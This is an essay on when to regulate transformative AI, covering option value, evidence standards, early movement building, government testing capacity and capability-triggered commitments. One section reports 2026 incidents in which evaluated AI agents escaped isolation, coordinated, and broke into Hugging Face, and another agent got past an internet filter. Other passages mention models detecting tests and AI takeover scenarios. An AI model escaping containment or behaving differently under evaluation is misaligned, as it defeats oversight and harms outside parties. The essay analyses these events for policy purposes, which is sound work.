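In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a precise reason to wait before making irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area. A planner who compares only expected costs and benefits will develop too readily, because new information about the area's value is useful only if the area is still there. Keeping it untouched therefore has an option value on top of its expected value.

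In a simple example with invented numbers, a company can release an AI system that brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it will do damage worth 150 in the second year. Tests during the first year will show whether it is dangerous.

- If the company can withdraw the system, releasing it now is worth 10 in the first year and an average of 9 in the second, or 19.
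- If the company cannot withdraw it, releasing it now is worth 20 minus an expected loss of 15, or 5.
- Waiting a year for the tests is worth 9.

The company should release the system now if it can withdraw it later, and otherwise wait, even though releasing it now has a positive expected value in both cases.

Rules can be irreversible too. Suppose a government makes AI developers buy an expensive licence, and all but three companies leave the market. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, repealing the law may not bring the others back, and the three survivors will lobby to keep it. Option value is then a reason to postpone the law, just as it is a reason to be careful with AI that could do irreversible harm. Which reason is stronger depends on how large each loss would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Some rules are easy to reverse, as the repeal of President Biden's executive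 order on AI showed.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to be very harmful, and some sectors that adopt it cannot switch back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage rises with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Companies will adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the damage.

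Acemoglu and Lensman argue that users should wait to adopt AI, but a regulator might have to act early to make them wait. A government that delays regulation may therefore speed up adoption. But slow adoption has little benefit if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, which is how LeCun thinks they learned to make jets safe. Society might then need to use AI widely enough to find its faults, but not so widely that it can no longer stop using it.

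### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a safety measure that would cost *C*. The risk is real with probability *p*, and if it is real, it will cause a loss of *L* unless a suitable measure prevents it. The measure available today would prove suitable with probability *s*. If the government waits, there is a probability *q* that evidence will arrive in time for it to adopt a suitable measure, also costing *C*.

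The expected cost of waiting is

*p* × (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

If the government waits and the risk is real, it pays for the later measure if the evidence arrives in time and suffers the loss if it doesn't. If the risk isn't real, waiting brings neither the expense nor the loss.

Suppose first that the government cannot correct an early measure that turns out to be badly aimed. Acting now then costs

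*C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*

which is less than the cost of waiting when

*C*(1 − *pq*) < *pL*(*s* − *q*)

The left side is positive, so acting now can be better than waiting only if *s* is greater than *q*, meaning that today's measure is more likely to fit than the evidence is to arrive in time.

If the government can correct a mistake, it gets a second chance when the early measure doesn't fit. The cost of acting now becomes

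*C* + *p*(1 − *s*) × (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

and acting now wins whenever

*C* < *ps* × (*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

The value of *s* no longer has to be greater than *q*. The table illustrates this with a measure that costs 1, a possible loss of 100, a 10% chance that the risk is real and a 30% chance that today's measure fits. These numbers are invented and not estimates of AI risk.

| Chance that evidence arrives in time | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now, no correction | Cost of acting now, correction possible |
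|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

With these numbers, a measure the government cannot correct is worth taking now only if *q* is below about 20%. The threshold rises to about 67% if the government can correct the measure.

The choice also depends on *p*, the probability that the risk is real. If *p* is below about 3%, waiting is better whatever the value of *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate *p*. The government needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 3%, which requires much less precision, but even that may be hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, so 3% may fall in the middle of the disputed range.

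The example leaves out two effects. First, a badly aimed measure may do harm beyond its cost, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, and this risk favours waiting. Second, a measure may change *q*. A law that made companies report accidents might be worthwhile even if it prevented no harm directly, because officials would learn of a danger sooner.

### How likely is the evidence to arrive in time?

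Evidence helps only if four things happen: a clear sign appears while people can still prevent the damage, someone able to act learns of it, that person is willing to act on it, and enough time remains to develop a suitable measure. If each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all four, *q*, is only about 41%.

The philosopher of technology David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that people can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, cities and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British Royal Commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Decades later, the problems of traffic and exhaust fumes were obvious, but people had built whole towns around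 the car.

Under Collingridge's dilemma, waiting may also make a measure much more expensive. If a late measure in the worked example cost 20 instead of 1, the cost of waiting with *q* at 50% would rise from 5.1 to 6.0. Most of that cost would still come from the chance of acting too late to prevent the loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that people might not act even on good evidence. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no such alarm for AGI, because every sign of its approach would be open to argument and experts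 who thought it was close would fear looking foolish.

Yudkowsky added that even the inventors of a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky chose cases where experts were too pessimistic. Many early predictions of human-level AI were too optimistic, but both kinds of mistake make it harder to recognise a real warning.

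His forecast has been only partly right. ChatGPT's success served as a kind of alarm and prompted the European rules for general-purpose models and Biden's short-lived order, but experts still disagreed about the danger. An alarm can therefore lead governments to act without producing the agreement needed to keep their measures in place.

Unlike an asteroid's path, an AI system's behaviour may also depend on whether someone is testing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor after he vetoed SB 1047, notes that AI models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do in normal use. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, Wei Dai worries about a more extreme case, in which superintelligent systems may be close by the time everyone can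 see that aligning AI is difficult, and could persuade people to believe whatever suits the systems.

Dai also gave Hanson a reason to start early that doesn't depend on foom. The safest ways to align AI may depend on hard philosophical questions that take a century to answer, so starting with only ten years' warning would be hopeless. Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on the time they take. He also doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected more from work on real systems once people could see what they looked like.

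Their disagreement is partly about whether extra people can replace extra years. One participant in the discussion guessed that progress on a software project is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a two-year emergency project would need ten billion people to match what ten people could do in twenty years. This is only a guess about a single project, and many separate teams trying different ideas would do better. But if safety research is even roughly like this, the money that Hanson wants donors to save could not make up for the lost time.

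### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Officials facing the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. An earlier edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that sudden leaps in AI capabilities could make it impossible to reduce some risks in time. Opponents of early regulation often ask for more evidence. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an article titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

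In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that evidence is essential, but that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they set the standard of evidence too high. New or hidden harms leave less evidence than familiar ones, even if they are more serious. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors conclude that governments should first pass rules that help people discover and study the risks.

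Bommasani and colleagues describe a similar pattern in tobacco and energy, where companies knew more about the harm than the public did. They argue that a government that relies on a company's own account of its products may wait a long time for evidence that already exists, though they don't claim that AI companies have the same motives. A strict standard of proof also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, or not to publish what they find.

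They count more than observed harm as evidence, including computer models, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. But physicists could predict this because they had a well-tested theory. No comparable theory predicts how a much more capable AI system will behave, so the example supports acting on predictions in general but doesn't show that predictions about AI are good enough to act on.

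Companies can see some danger thresholds coming and prepare for them. In February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, because it might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass casualties. In May, the company added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4, since it could not rule out that the model needed them. Three months' warning was enough because Anthropic already knew what danger to test for and how it would respond. If nobody has thought of a danger beforehand, it might take three months just to work out what to measure.

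Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and his co-authors, and the California report all recommend that governments collect more information about AI. They disagree about what governments should do until that information arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, while Casper and his co-authors think this leaves the public exposed to harms that are hard to demonstrate in advance. The worked example suggests that the standard of proof should vary between measures, because a rule that officials can easily correct needs much less support than one they cannot.

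### The incidents of 2026

The events of summer 2026 are a rare test of how quickly companies and governments respond to evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

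At least two incidents before the attack on Hugging Face were evidence of trouble, but they became public only afterwards, too late to serve as a warning. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes one in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and another in June, a breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI cites both as examples of the danger of under-reporting and warns that limits on the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act could let similar incidents go unreported.

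OpenAI responded within weeks. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its next model after internal safety tests.

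Governments did less. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September. On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord is therefore easy to correct if its measures prove misguided, but companies can also abandon good measures without penalty.

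Some of the response has lasted longer than the first pause. OpenAI's safety and alignment research effort was still growing in September, and researchers hired for such work are likely to stay after a pause ends. Outside access to companies has also continued, though on the companies' terms, as the cuts to METR's public report on Anthropic showed.

The attack partly supports Hanson, because a serious fault appeared in systems that people could still stop, the damage was limited, and OpenAI had strong reasons to respond. But those reasons had not been enough to prevent the attack, and the victim was an outside company. OpenAI's first response did not prevent another escape two months later. Learning by trial and error, as LeCun recommends, may take several rounds even when everyone knows something has gone wrong.

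For accidents of this kind, the chance of getting evidence in time may be fairly high, because people can prepare for the next failure after seeing the first. They learn much less from these accidents about a danger that stays hidden until AI systems are powerful enough to resist correction. Suppose *q* is 70% for the visible kind of accident and 15% for the hidden danger. With the other numbers from the worked example, a government should wait for evidence about the visible accidents but act now on the hidden danger, even if it can't correct its measure later. But today's measures may be less likely to fit a danger that nobody has observed. If *s* were below about 12% for the hidden danger, even a measure that the government could correct would be worse than waiting. LawAI argues that governments facing such deep uncertainty should focus on keeping their options open.

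## What is worth doing before the shape of transformative AI is clear?

Keeping options open takes preparation. A government cannot choose between ways of controlling a new AI system if it employs nobody who can test one, and hiring such people may take years. In his 2014 essay on the timing of work, Ord accepted that nearsightedness is a reason to wait, but he also described four ways early work can do more good. It can change a movement's course, make lasting improvements to people's abilities, help a field grow, or complete the first of many stages that must be done in order.

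### Four reasons to start early

An early change of course saves more effort than a late one. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should train people with more general skills. In AI safety, MIRI moved from agent foundations to policy and public communication in 2024. If a review had persuaded it to move in 2016, it would have had eight more years to work on them. But reviewers need evidence, and in 2016 nobody had yet built powerful AI by training huge networks on text, so they might well have advised MIRI to carry on.

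Self-improvement is worth more early because people can use a new ability for longer. A government institute that learns to test AI models securely in 2026 can apply that skill to every later model. Ord counted only improvements that last and need little upkeep, and he included political influence among them. But Cook and Corlouer assumed that influence over AI developers loses about a quarter of its value each year. At that rate, only about 3% of influence gained in 2026 would remain in 2038, Ord's median year for transformative AI.

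Growth means using work now to make more work possible later. Money in the stock market might pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow much faster, because each new member may recruit others. AI governance is an example. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls not knowing what the political scientist Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help.

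Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Steady growth of 20% a year would take about 25 years to do this on its own. It would turn one hour into nine over twelve years, and into only two and a half over five years. Growth also levels off once the most receptive people have joined, and Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

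Ord's last reason is *serial depth*, the number of stages people must complete one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Research on learning from human preferences had some of this depth. Five years passed between the first tests on simulated robots and InstructGPT, and only then could researchers study how such a chatbot goes wrong in everyday use. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, which might not make up for the risk of working on the wrong problem.

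He concluded that people should put more of their early effort into changing course, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. He thought work on growth or direction could quite plausibly produce ten times as much value if done early. If this guess uses the same baseline as his tenfold discount on specific research, an early hour of movement building is worth a hundred early hours of specific research. Both effects would be smaller if the wait were shorter than the decades he had in mind.

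Ord made exceptions for early research that can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the subject, or give a movement something concrete to show its donors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have done more good by describing accidents in terms that machine-learning researchers recognised than by proposing remedies.

### Projects that take years

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought lists projects that can achieve a great deal, but only after several years:

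- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement or community
- writing a book
- doing foundational research
- completing a PhD
- making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for readers to act on it. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. With a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, a new book would still keep about 80% of its value.

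By Ord's estimate, a five-year project has a 20% chance of finishing too late, so it has to be 1.25 times as good as one that pays off immediately. A ten-year project has to be about 1.7 times as good, because its chance of finishing too late is about 40% if the probability rises evenly between Ord's estimates for five and twelve years. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

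This advice depends on whose timelines are right. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best human experts is 2030. If transformative effects followed quickly, a book begun in 2026 would probably come too late. Ord's examples are also successes, such as Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity. It has attracted more than 10,000 people. A fair estimate of what long projects achieve would also include books that nobody read and organisations that closed.

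Some of Ord's advice for a long wait takes very little effort to follow. He suggests considering plans that could not work in today's world, and being less willing to compromise one's values to please the people who now run companies and governments. He also advises against making claims that would discredit whoever made them if transformative AI arrived later than expected, and against spending much time on daily AI news.

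### What can wait for AI researchers

One reason to wait is that if AI systems become good researchers, they may soon outdo anything people achieve beforehand. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A sceptic might say that people need to work only on alignment now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

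MacAskill and Moorhouse think that working on some problems now has limited value. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand is useful mainly for the period before then. Nanotechnology will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for it now, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

Other problems may arise before AI can help with them. A small group might use only moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Others could not then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of an AI takeover, since AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

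The chance to act on a problem may also pass before the problem appears. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many armed drones they build later. Countries may make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Political leaders and company directors usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

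Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain power. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of developing superintelligence first and then controlling everything. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of the world's resources is worth far more to it than the last. If controlling everything is worth 1 and value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. But the winner could break an agreement it made earlier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it would be very hard to make such promises credible.

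People can also make AI useful for a problem sooner by collecting data or writing clear research questions. Officials may need to change their own rules first. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, civil servants on sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best AI models in 2025. Developers also need to decide how an AI adviser should behave in difficult cases, such as when it has been told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Machine-learning researchers can influence such decisions by refusing to work for reckless companies, but they will lose most of this influence once AI does their research.

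MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people must buy before they see smoke. They argue that people would lose little by doing much of it, even if an intelligence explosion never comes. That is a fair claim about training a few experts, but less so about regulations that slow AI development, which they also consider.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect to foresee every problem. If the scientific and technological progress of the century after 1925 had happened in ten years, even people who tried hard to prepare would have missed many of the most important developments. They therefore favour measures that help people make good decisions in many situations, along with specific measures that would be useful in most futures.

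### Building the state's capacity

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
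4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now while rapidly hiring experts, testing AI models and setting up secure ways to share information. They also want governments to help AI companies protect their models from theft, since a government cannot control the use of a model that a foreign power has stolen. Their main example of government capacity is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. For emergencies, they suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on at short notice.

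They base their case against detailed rules on the history of regulation. In 1992, the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They argue that the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Two examples are too few to tell how often early regulation fails, but they do illustrate the problem of writing rules for a particular device.

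Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that if transformative AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. But they overlook the competition for skilled people. An expert who joins a ministry is no longer available for safety research, and a minister who uses political support to pass one measure may have too little left for another. A 5% chance of helping is a poor reason to choose a project if the same people could work on one with a 20% chance.

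Bullock (2026) accepts that libertarians may worry that the strategy gives the government new powers it will then look for excuses to use. He cannot promise that nobody will misuse them. But he thinks AI companies would also benefit from a capable government, because a sudden public demand for regulation could otherwise produce crude rules.

A more serious worry is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. In their longer essay, Winter and Bullock reply that expert staff, information and safety tests do not give officials much power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise those officials. They chose not to recommend wider emergency powers, citing the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to be abusing such powers to punish the company for its position in contract talks. But supervision by elected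 politicians helps little if those politicians are abusing power. Their most promising suggestion for this case is to let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would require reliable tests of how the systems respond to such orders.

AI companies could also gain too much influence over an agency, since it may depend on them for staff and information. Publishing some of that information would let outsiders check the agency's conclusions.

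New capacity may also go to waste. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report safety tests and security measures to the Department of Commerce. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned even this after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the American testing agency in law and give it more money, which would make the agency harder for one president to close. *AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay on transformative AI policy that draws on British examples, also warns that governments may close a new institution if it becomes too powerful.

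### Definitions that regulators can update

A legislature can make a law more durable by fixing its purpose and letting an agency update the technical details. For example, the law might require safety tests for the most capable AI models and let the agency decide which models count. *AI & Policy 1/3* gives the similar example of Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets carbon targets but leaves open how to meet them.

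California's SB 1047 shows what can go wrong without this flexibility. The bill, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that R1 would have made the threshold more or less obsolete, and that the legislature would have needed many months to pass a new bill. The comparison is a little unfair because the $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and other research costs, but even a total several times larger would have been well below the threshold.

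Letting an agency update a threshold does not help if the law applies it to the wrong kind of thing. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's training compute threshold, but the Act applies the extra duties to models, and regulators cannot apply them to companies instead. It is often unclear whether someone who modifies a model has created a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

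A definition can fall behind even when an agency can update it. If AI abilities double every four months and the agency updates its definition once a year, abilities will grow eightfold between updates. The agency would need current test results and enough staff to act on them, so this design depends on the capacity that Winter and Bullock recommend.

The main objection is that voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures. A fixed limit also reassures small companies that a law will not suddenly apply to them, which is probably why California's legislators added the $100 million figure. Winter and Bullock accept these disadvantages, but would limit what an agency can decide and keep it under close political supervision. Parliament or Congress could, for instance, let the agency change the threshold for safety tests but not add new duties.

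### Reporting and audits

Governments can ask for information before they know what rules they will need. A *transparency requirement* makes a company publish information, while a *reporting requirement* makes it send information to an agency, which can keep trade secrets and dangerous details private. Both give officials practice at handling this information before an emergency.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are mainly transparency laws. They require the largest AI developers to publish their policies for preventing catastrophic harm. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in April 2026 that the New York law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more detail. Companies must describe their overall safety approach, explain how each model complies with it, and send some of these documents to the European AI Office.

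Winter and Bullock admit that the state laws mostly require documents that leading companies were already producing voluntarily. Such a law still prevents a company from quietly stopping, but officials may not learn much from it. The next step would be independent audits, in which an auditor checks whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Both checks are necessary because a company can easily comply with a vague plan.

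Employees may know about dangers that never appear in official reports. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger even if their company has broken no law. That protection could matter because the law covers so little of what AI developers do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

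Congress could also stop states from experimenting. In 2025, a proposed federal law would have prevented states from enforcing most AI rules for up to ten years, with no national rules to replace them. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock prefer one set of national reporting rules to many state ones, but want Congress to pass the national rules before overriding the states. Congress rarely passes laws of this kind, so a ban on state rules might have lasted a long time even if it was a mistake.

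### Commitments triggered by measured abilities

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if AI reaches a certain ability. Karnofsky described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). For instance, a company might promise that if its model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it will delay the model's release or further development until it has safeguards that prevent users from getting this help. The company can make this promise without predicting when the ability will arrive, but someone has to think of the danger in advance and know how to test for the ability.

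The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. If an AI ability doubles every *d* months and the safeguards take *L* months to build, a dangerous level *D* requires a trigger no higher than

*D* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and safeguards take eight months to build. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer must start building safeguards by the time that length reaches 40 hours. The threshold falls to 10 hours if progress speeds up and the length doubles every two months. A developer that relies on the old trend could therefore start much too late.

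Even a well-chosen trigger may fail if tests cannot show whether a model has reached it. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether the model had passed either of these triggers. A company could act as soon as the top of the range crosses the trigger, which would reduce the chance of missing a danger but cause more false alarms, each of which might delay a useful model.

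Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has publicly kept a commitment of this kind. He explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) that he opposed SB 1047 partly because AI models could not yet reflect on their work and correct their mistakes well enough to worry him. He promised to change his position if that changed. When OpenAI released o1, he tested it for a few weeks and decided that it met his condition. A year later, he supported SB 53. He relied on his own judgement instead of a test score, but he had stated the condition in advance, and keeping his word required little sacrifice.

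Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a much more demanding commitment, a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had not paused under the pledge before removing it, so we don't know whether the company would have kept it.

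A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that if one company pauses while the others continue, a less careful developer may take the lead. But a close race also pressures every company to neglect safety, so Anthropic dropped the pledge for the situation in which outsiders might need it most. Anthropic had earlier kept to a less demanding part of its policy when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them. Such commitments seem more reliable when they require precautions that a company can take without falling behind.

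A law could apply the same trigger to every company, which would remove much of the competitive reason to break it. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that a group of companies might write better voluntary safety standards than a government could, but cannot force a company that leaves the group to follow them. But national laws do not bind foreign competitors, and politicians can rewrite a trigger too, though they might at least have to do so in public and explain why. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments would find it easier to agree on this before they knew which of them would lose by it.

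### Do flexible rules ask too little?

Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may find all this far too weak. Publishing a safety plan does not make an AI system safe, and even a well-staffed agency may be unable to do more than describe a dangerous project if it has no power to stop it. Winter and Bullock reply that bans on advanced AI development have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in Europe or the United States. They argue that people who want stricter rules should still support more government capacity, since those rules would need competent officials to enforce them.

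This reply is convincing about hiring and testing, because strict rules would fail without them, but less convincing about when to adopt the rules. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that regulation is hard to reverse and that governments should generally not plan around breakthroughs that have not happened. He prefers measures that would be useful even if transformative AI never came. Yet he expects AI politics to become coarser and more populist. One of his readers pointed out that if he is right, waiting may make it clearer which policies are wise while making those policies harder to pass.

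Legislators can partly avoid this problem by passing a conditional rule while they can still agree on it. They might require stronger security only for models that reach a certain level in tests, which would cost companies little until a model reached that level. They could also set a date to review both the test and the requirement, and replace the test if researchers found a better one. *AI & Policy 1/3* gives the regular review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for revising rules.

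Winter and Bullock do not say exactly when governments should move from preparing to regulating, and Bullock accepts that people will disagree about it. Without an agreed trigger, officials may keep gathering evidence until it is too late to act on it. But a trigger is useless if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it. Governments therefore have good reason to build testing capacity and agree on some triggers at the same time.

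### Work for soon and later scenarios

The table gives rough judgements based on these arguments. "Soon" means transformative AI arrives within about five years, and "later" means it takes at least fifteen.

| Kind of work | If it arrives soon | If it arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research on today's AI systems | Most likely to fit, if it finishes in time | May fit the wrong design, but can still train researchers |
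| Founding fields, training students, writing books | Many results come too late | Growth has time to build up |
| Work that AI will soon do better, such as searching for drugs by hand | Little lasting value | Useful for many years first |
| Agreements to share power | Urgent, because the likely winner may soon be clear | More time to negotiate, but governments may change their minds |
| Expert staff and testing in government | Useful if the staff are ready in time | Useful if funding survives several elections |
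| Definitions that regulators can update | Helpful if designs change quickly | Very important, because today's terms will probably be out of date |
| Reporting, audits and whistleblower protection | Can reveal dangers if the duties begin soon | Can build long records, but the questions will need updating |
| Commitments triggered by measured abilities | Useful for dangers that people can already test for | Need new tests, and give companies and politicians more chances to weaken them |
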